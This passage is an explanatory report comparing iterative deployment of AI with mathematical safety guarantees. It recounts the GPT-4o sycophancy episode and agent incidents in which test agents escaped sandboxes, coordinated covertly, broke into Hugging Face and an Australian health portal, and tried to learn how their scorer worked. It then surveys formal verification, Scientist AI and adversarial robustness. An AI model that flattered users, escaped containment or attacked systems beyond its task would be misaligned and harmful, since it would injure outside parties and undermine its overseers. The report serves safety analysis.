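OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

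The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

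The pre-release tests gave little warning of sycophancy. Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were thinking more of tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease.

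A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and the fault was that the model had become too good at getting people to like it. Ten times as many users would only have made the misleading result more precise. The rule of three has the same limitation, since a trial is counted as clean whenever nobody recognises a failure.

OpenAI acted fast once the model was in general use. By Sunday, staff could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took around 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

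Real use exposed this fault, but OpenAI could have thought to test for it before release. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had found that people and the automated scorers trained on their judgements sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A release test based on that finding might well have stopped the update.

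The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI's account does not include an estimate of how many had acted on it. People noticed the fault quickly because it was so pronounced. A slightly more flattering model might have stayed in service for months, because few users complain about being flattered.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Iterative deployment is based on the assumption that failures during internal testing are harmless. A series of incidents in 2026 showed that this is no longer true for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Developers test agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to prevent the agents' actions from affecting other systems.

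In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this without any person directing it.

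OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

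OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Its technical report, which OpenAI published alongside its summary on 26 August, gives the sequence:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service meant for installing software. By 26 May, agents had also used this service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both around that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance.
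- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI investigated the next day, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.
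- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company, and it went public the next day.

OpenAI took nine days to connect the main intrusion to its own agents. By then, about eight weeks had passed since staff first saw the warning signs. The company says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

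The repair in early July closed the routes that staff knew about. This works well against an ordinary software fault, which stays where it is, but these agents were searching for a way out. They behaved more like an adversary, which the rule of three does not account for, and the repair contained them for about a day.

OpenAI also found that agents probed the systems around them more and more during one of the training runs behind the research model. The training rewarded this probing, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more inclined to do the same in July. Iteration improves a system when developers correct its failures between versions, but the next round of training can reinforce a failure that nobody recognises.

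The failures were also concentrated in a small part of the test. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that agents usually started looking for ways to cheat after receiving a task that had mistakenly been made impossible. Good behaviour on the other 700 tasks would have given little warning of these failures.

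OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor that could exceed 100. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means that a clean record with the public product is weak evidence of how a research version will behave inside the company with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning to check much of its other work, but not these tests. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, though perhaps optimistic, because it had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and it has paused some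 training.

METR's inquiry is a useful check on OpenAI's account, but it was narrow. The investigators spent six days on site and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. Their inquiry did not cover detection and response, so the dates above come from OpenAI alone.

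The two reports also disagree about the cause of the attack. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, keeping answer keys out of reach would not have removed the main motive.

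### Other incidents and late disclosure

Other organisations testing OpenAI's models had incidents soon afterwards. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation. OpenAI says the activity was contained within about an hour of being detected. The next day Irregular, another outside evaluator, reported a separate incident. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has described similar escapes from sandboxes, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

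An earlier case in Australia took much longer to surface. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

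Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI found the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The Australian public learned of the breach in late September, more than three months after it happened. The government's systems had also failed to detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that the official investigation will examine why. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent had viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public.

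OpenAI announced on 25 September that agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites. Ruskin (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*, lists two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and one connected with census data. Agents had also taken over a German wiki, which OpenAI discussed publicly only after a Reuters story. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, testing or use.

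Fortune (2026) reports that European rules give developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Australia waited 29 days, longer than either deadline, although the European rule does not cover notices to Australia.

These delays hold up repairs by people outside the company, who cannot start until they know that something has happened. They also make iterative deployment harder to judge from public evidence, because the known incidents will be an incomplete sample if companies disclose late or only after press reports.

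### Frequent, visible and reversible failures

The GPT-4o update and the two best-documented agent incidents took very different lengths of time to recognise.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 April 2025 | 11 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
| Earlier warnings | Testers' unease | Late May, 27 June, 5 July | None reported |
| OpenAI recognises its part | 27 April | 20 July | By 12 August |
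| Time to recognition | 3 days | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| What OpenAI could not undo | Actions taken on bad advice | Exposure of private data | Exposure of non-public files |

The number of failures a fault causes before the company corrects it depends on how often the fault appears, how much the system is used and how long the correction takes. A fault that appears once in a million uses, in a system used a billion times a day, will cause 3,000 failures in three days and 54,000 in 54. If each failure is a wrong opening time for a museum, the company can fix the fault and apologise, but even 3,000 failures are far too many if each one destroys a hospital's records.

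Iterative deployment works best when a fault is frequent enough to appear soon, visible enough for someone to report, and reversible once the company knows about it. Clumsy translations, programs that do not run and refusals to answer harmless questions usually meet all three conditions. The exaggerated praise in the GPT-4o update mostly met them, since millions of people saw it and the company could restore the old version in a day.

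Even frequent faults can go unnoticed in deployment if their effects are hard to see. A model can tell people what they want to hear millions of times and still get good ratings, and an agent may read files without the website's owner noticing anything wrong. Better monitoring can reveal some of these faults if it covers internal work as well as public products and if the people who receive alerts have the authority to stop a run.

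Monitoring helps much less with failures that are both rare and irreversible. The first failure may do the damage that monitoring is meant to prevent, and a long record without one is only weak evidence that none will occur, as Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft. Developers therefore need evidence before release that covers cases nobody has yet seen. A proof can sometimes provide this evidence, but random testing cannot.

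## What a mathematical guarantee consists of

A mathematical guarantee of safety has four parts. The model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, and the specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. The certificate shows that the modelled system meets the specification. It may be a full proof, or a fact from which a proof follows easily. The checker is a person or program that confirms the certificate is valid.

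Anyone who relies on the guarantee has to trust the model, the specification and the checker, but not whoever produced the certificate, because a faulty certificate should fail the check. Finding a certificate can take far more work than checking it. For example, most people would need a while to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but one multiplication confirms it.

### A heater that must not overheat a room

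Suppose an electric heater must never bring a room above 25°C. Once a minute, a controller reads a thermometer. If the reading is below 24°C, it runs the heater for the next minute, and otherwise it keeps the heater off. The engineer's model of the room makes four assumptions:

- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.2°C.
- The room warms by at most 0.5°C in a minute with the heater on.
- In the first minute after the heater goes off, its hot metal warms the room by at most another 0.3°C.
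- The room does not warm up at any other time.

The engineer might first try to show that a room at 25°C or below will still be at 25°C or below a minute later. This fails because, if the heater has just gone off, leftover heat could take a room at 25°C to 25.3°C. The certificate is a stronger condition that works: the room is never above 25°C, and it is never above 24.7°C at the end of any minute with the heater on. The engineer checks this condition by going through the three things that can happen in the next minute.

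1. The heater is on. The reading was below 24°C, so the true temperature was below 24.2°C, and it ends the minute below 24.7°C.
2. The heater is off but was on in the previous minute. The room was at 24.7°C or below, and the leftover heat adds at most 0.3°C, so it stays at 25°C or below.
3. The heater is off and was off in the previous minute. The room does not warm up.

So if the room starts at 24.7°C or below, the condition holds forever. A few lines of arithmetic cover every sequence of temperatures that the model allows, over any length of time, which no number of test runs could do. The proof has no slack, because the threshold and the three margins add up to exactly 25 (24 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3). It would not work for a thermometer that can be wrong by 0.3°C.

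The four statements about the room remain assumptions. The room could overheat despite the proof if sunlight warms it, somebody hangs a coat over the thermometer, or the switch jams on. The specification is also incomplete, since a controller that never turns the heater on would satisfy it but could let the pipes freeze.

### Testing a verified compiler

Engineers have used proofs of this kind on ordinary software for years, and others have tried to break the results. Some of the best evidence concerns compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can introduce an error even when the code is correct.

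*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing eleven compilers for C, a programming language that most operating systems use. The researchers' tool, Csmith, wrote random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The C standard leaves the result of some operations open, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour so that every program had a single correct output.

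The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

They reported 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

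Testing found bugs in CompCert, a compiler from the French public research institute Inria, even though its developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1, and the code CompCert produced gave the result as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the code first and was outside the proof. Two more occurred because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The program that processes CompCert's output detected the oversized numbers.

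Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith found bugs in every other compiler's middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it run faster, but found none in CompCert's.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because CompCert handles only a subset of C. Csmith also generated no programs that used floating-point numbers or text strings, so its clean run is not evidence about those. Testing alone also achieved a great deal. LLVM mistranslated about 0.2% of Csmith's programs in version 1.9 and 0.0002% in version 2.8, although the rate reached 7.5% in one version in between. The 0.0002% rate probably makes LLVM look more reliable than it was, since its developers had been fixing bugs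 that Csmith found. Still, a thousandfold improvement is impressive, and many users would gladly accept two errors in a million. The proof added the apparent absence of a whole class of errors from the part of CompCert it covered.

### Where verified systems fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The rules they follow, called protocols, are hard to get right.

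Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, all in the parts that users of a guarantee have to take on trust and none in the protocols. When they examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many at the protocol level.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not |
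| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |

The eleven connection bugs occurred because the proofs relied on conditions that did not hold when the programs ran. Chapar's proof, for example, relied on a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the program used a network service that can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, a user could see a reply but not the message it answered.

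In a typical system, this connecting code, together with the specifications and helper tools, was only a few hundred lines, while whole systems had between 20,000 and 54,000. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that focuses on these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs in the operating system or hardware, which were outside its scope. But the findings give a tester a good idea of where to start, which nobody has for a large unverified program.

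Neither study involved an attacker. DARPA, the American defence research agency, included attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Teams from universities and companies rebuilt the software of vehicles including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. They used seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had proved that its code meets its specification. It served partly to separate the flight controls from less critical programs on the same computer. Professional hackers who were given control of one of those less critical programs could not use it to reach the flight controls.

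A failed attack is only a test result, and other attackers might have done better. The design is important for AI, though. The engineers proved the properties of a small component that isolated the rest of the helicopter's systems, instead of proving everything correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of the same kind for AI systems. Most of its seventeen contributors worked at universities, while David Dalrymple ran a programme on this approach at the British agency ARIA. In the paper, a guarantee has three parts, which are a "world model", a "safety specification" and a "verifier" that produces a certificate others can audit.

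The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after a system gives its output. Without one, an engineer can prove only that the output has a certain form, for example that a drug-design program never names a molecule on a banned list. To show that a new molecule will not poison anyone, the engineer needs a model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. They would also like the public to have a say in how much risk the specification allows.

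The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will meet the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. If no such limit can be proven, an estimate of it that becomes exact as computing power grows can still serve as a guarantee.

World models also vary in how strong a guarantee they can support. At the lowest level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, there is no world model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of how people will react to it.

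The case for this effort rests on the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspections presumably helped too. The paper is a position statement and research plan. Its examples of existing success, such as proofs that a robot will not collide with anything, come from narrow settings where engineers can write down both the model and the specification.

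### LawZero and its Scientist AI

LawZero is seeking a guarantee for a much more general system. Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to the 2024 paper, launched it in Montréal on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. It had been incubated at Mila, the AI institute he founded. LawZero (2025) said it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

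A later Gates Foundation grant brought the total to $35 million, according to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" in a year.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the argument behind that optimism in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They think current training methods can give an AI system goals that nobody specified. A language model learns to imitate people, who have goals, and further training then rewards it for how its answers affect whoever judges them. The flattery in the GPT-4o update is a mild example. Their alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and it would work in three stages.

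1. Sorting the data. A program labels each piece of training data either as a fact or as a claim that somebody made. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the record states only that the website said so on a certain date.
2. Prediction. The predictor learns to explain these records. Whenever somebody has claimed X, "X is true" must be among the possible explanations it considers, so it has to estimate how likely X is instead of just learning that people say it. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating them correctly on all the data.
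3. The guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out and if it does not. If releasing it would raise the risk by more than a set amount, the system withholds it.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of harm. If that chance is one in 10,000 when the system stays silent and one in 1,000 when it answers, answering raises the log-odds by about 2.3. A guardrail that allows a rise of at most 1 would block the answer.

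Most of the safety argument depends on a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Training may reward the predictor for matching the posterior, but never for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. The rule also bars developers from choosing between two versions by comparing how their predictions turned out in use, though they can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run as ordinary observations. OpenAI's release loop, which uses ratings and A/B tests to decide what to keep, would break this rule at several points.

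### What the theorem proves

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, so repeated runs would give different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a fixed limit compared with withholding every answer. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training score, which measures how far each predictor is from the posterior.

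Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. Each band's share starts at no more than R and grows by a factor of at most C, so it never exceeds C × R. The overall probability is an average of these shares, so it cannot exceed C × R either. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, this probability would be at most one in a million.

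Those two numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C directly, so the strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on their arguments that both are small.

To support a small R, the paper uses the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users before the specified harm occurred. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because the example does. A predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with a distressed person is harmless might make most of the 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and the share of such predictors could be closer to one in a hundred.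 According to an appendix, dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors barely affect the training score.

The argument for a small C is that training includes no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, and researchers can partly test it by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would show that the claim is false, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

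For readers who reject these assumptions, the paper has a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior and be about as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This does not show that the posterior is safe enough. It may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it, and many answers that each pass the guardrail might do harm together. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added up, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check for this cumulative harm or assume it does not happen.

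The table sets the result beside the heater and CompCert.

| Part | Heater | CompCert | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four assumptions about the room and thermometer | Definitions of C and of each processor's instructions | A description of the data, the training process and the use of answers |
| Specification | Never above 25°C | The translation behaves like the original | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor |
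| Certificate | A condition that stays true from minute to minute | A computer-readable proof | A written proof |
| Checker | Anyone who can add | A proof-checking program | Other researchers |

The Scientist AI column describes a design that does not yet exist in full. The paper lists requirements for the program that sorts the data, for instance, but gives no finished method for writing it.

The theorem also applies only to goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse of honest predictions, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deceptive queries crafted by attackers, and interactions among several predictors. They also exclude the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. This last exclusion matters a great deal commercially because AI companies are now building agents.

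LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) recommends the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' most advanced systems, but says its argument does not show that larger agents built on the predictor are safe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, says that Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing the guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be that reliable in practice or arrive in time to matter.

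### Human goals are hard to specify

"Never exceed 25°C" is easier to write down than "never give harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. One could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

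They propose specifying less. In a narrow application, engineers can often replace "harm" with something measurable, such as a limit on how dangerous a proposed molecule may be to people. They can also require a system to satisfy several imperfect specifications at once, and they should choose goals it can fully achieve. For example, a heater can fully achieve the goal of keeping a room below 25°C. If it must instead make the room as comfortable as possible, the goal always rewards doing more, perhaps in ways its designers would not like.

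Bengio and colleagues propose describing the harm in ordinary language. If the description has several reasonable readings, the predictor should give weight to each, so a reading under which an answer is dangerous makes the guardrail more likely to block that answer. They admit that a definition of harm able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people want, but they think a guardrail can work with a less perfect definition.

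The first reply is convincing for robots, medical devices and software with a clearly defined task. Neither reply removes the problem for a general chatbot. Engineers could usefully prove that the chatbot never reveals a password or deletes a file, but those guarantees would not have ruled out the flattery in GPT-4o.

### The world is too complicated to model

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the assumptions about the heater have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any minute. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, the guaranteed probability of staying safe would be only about 59%. If the chance of failure were one in a billion, it would be 99.95%.

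It is hard to know ε. By the rule of three, supporting even the one-in-a-million figure would take three million minutes, or almost six years, without a failure. With the proof, engineers need to test the system's assumptions instead of the whole system. This is often an improvement, because a laboratory can test a hundred thermometers at once and much of their physics is known. Researchers have no comparable way to test assumptions about how a country's voters will react to a new technology.

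However, a model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The proof then has to hold for every case in that range. The heater proof already does this for the room's occupants, who can open a window whenever they like, as long as it is colder outside.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger to humanity only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work. They infer that if such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be too. This inference seems hasty, because a guarantee has to cover every path events could take, not just the one on which a plan succeeds. Whatever an AI system has learned about the world also may not be in a form that people can audit.

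Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Fonseca and colleagues' experience supports this. Once they knew which assumptions the proofs relied on, they could aim their tests at a few hundred lines of code.

### Large networks are hard to analyse

CompCert's developers wrote the compiler and its proof together, so each translation step has a reason that the proof can use. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of a neural network, and a large network has billions of them. Researchers have proved limited properties of some networks, mostly image classifiers, but they have not proved that a large language model is safe in general use.

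Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that this may be unnecessary. A guarantee can apply to the network's output, or to a simple component that controls what the network can do, even if nobody understands the network. In the heater example, a neural network could decide when to heat the room, perhaps by learning when the occupants come home. If a simple switch kept the heater off whenever the reading was 24°C or higher, the proof would still hold, and it wouldn't need to describe the network. The HACMS engineers did much the same when they put a verified barrier between the flight controls and everything else.

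This works if the controlling component can recognise a dangerous action and has something safe to do instead. Switching off is usually safe for a heater but not for an aircraft's engines in flight. Bengio and colleagues likewise assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will also make proofs easier to produce, which would let engineers verify larger components. Engineers would then need a checker, because the proofs would come from systems that nobody has reason to trust.

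Scientist AI cannot avoid the objection in this way, because its guardrail relies on the predictor, which would itself be a large neural network. The predictor might internally represent a danger that it does not report. Bengio and colleagues reply that it must reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, which people can inspect and which training penalises when they are inconsistent. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network could hold information that never appears in those statements. They argue that the predictor would have to keep its misleading answers consistent across many queries to do serious harm, and their theorem implies that this is unlikely if R and C are as small as they expect.

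## Adversarial robustness under testing and under proof

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and several universities showed that they could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and most of what they have proved about trained neural networks concerns this kind of failure. Some researchers attack their own classifiers and train on the results, while others try to prove that no small change can alter the answer. Both groups use the same image datasets and largely the same definition of success, so their results are unusually easy to compare.

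### The worst-case loss

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. Its loss on a picture is a number that shrinks as the correct label pulls further ahead. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on pictures as they are. A robust classifier also needs a low worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed alteration could cause. For a picture x with correct label y,

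worst-case loss = max L(x′, y), over all x′ in which no value differs from x by more than ε.

The limit ε defines what counts as a small change. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. If ε lets an attacker change each of these 3,072 values by up to two levels, one picture has up to 5³⁰⁷² possible versions. That number has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody can test every version. Finding the exact worst case is also NP-hard, meaning that every known method can take impossibly long on a large network.

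A toy classifier, small enough to work out by hand, takes a picture with two pixels, whose brightnesses are a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a + b and a − b, replaces any negative result with zero, and subtracts the second result from the first. The answer, m, is the correct label's lead over the other label. Here m = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive, so the classifier is right. The usual loss for two labels, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is 0.51.

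Now suppose an attacker may change each brightness by up to 0.1. As long as a is larger than b, the lead m equals 2b, so the attacker does best by lowering b to 0.1. This reduces the lead to 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.60. Because the lead is still positive, no allowed alteration changes the answer. Real networks are far too complicated to simplify like this, so researchers have to approximate the worst-case loss from below or above.

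### Searching for a bad alteration

In adversarial training, a program searches for an allowed alteration to each training picture that raises the loss, and the network then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the method its standard form in 2017. In the toy example, the search might stop at b = 0.15, where the lead is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. The search can underestimate the worst-case loss, which is 0.60 here, but it can't overestimate it.

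When a search finds nothing, either the network is robust or the search was too weak, and the result alone is not enough to tell which. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has missed, and researchers have often wrongly assumed that a network was robust because a search failed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they examined, even though the designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a cycle in which each new defence counters the attacks known at the time and somebody then designs an attack that gets past it.

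The method from Madry and colleagues was one of the few that held up in the 2018 study. Researchers now usually test such networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong automatic attacks, which makes results easier to compare. The share of pictures a network classifies correctly under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on the share it would classify correctly under every allowed alteration.

### Bounding the output with intervals

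Certified training works from above, by lowering the worst loss that the developer cannot rule out. Its simplest tool is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range and carries the ranges through to the output. For the toy classifier, with changes of up to 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

1. Brightness a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
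2. The sum a + b therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The difference a − b lies between 0.2 (the smallest a minus the largest b) and 0.6 (the largest a minus the smallest b).
3. Neither range includes a negative number, so replacing negatives with zero changes nothing.
4. The lead m is at least 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and at most 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A lead of zero is a tie, so the method fails to certify this picture, although the true minimum lead is 0.2. The loss at a lead of zero is 0.69, above the true worst case of 0.60. If the attacker can change each brightness by at most 0.05, the same steps give a lead of at least 0.2, which certifies the picture.

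The bound is loose because step 4 combines the lowest possible a + b with the highest possible a − b, which would require a to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. A simpler example is a network that computes x − x for some x between −0.1 and 0.1. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

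One remedy is to split the problem. If the toy calculation runs once for a between 0.5 and 0.6 and once for a between 0.6 and 0.7, the lead is at least 0.1 in both halves, which certifies the picture at the larger limit too. Modern verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, combine splitting with tighter bounds than plain intervals. A good verifier has to choose its splits carefully because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

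### What certificates cost in accuracy

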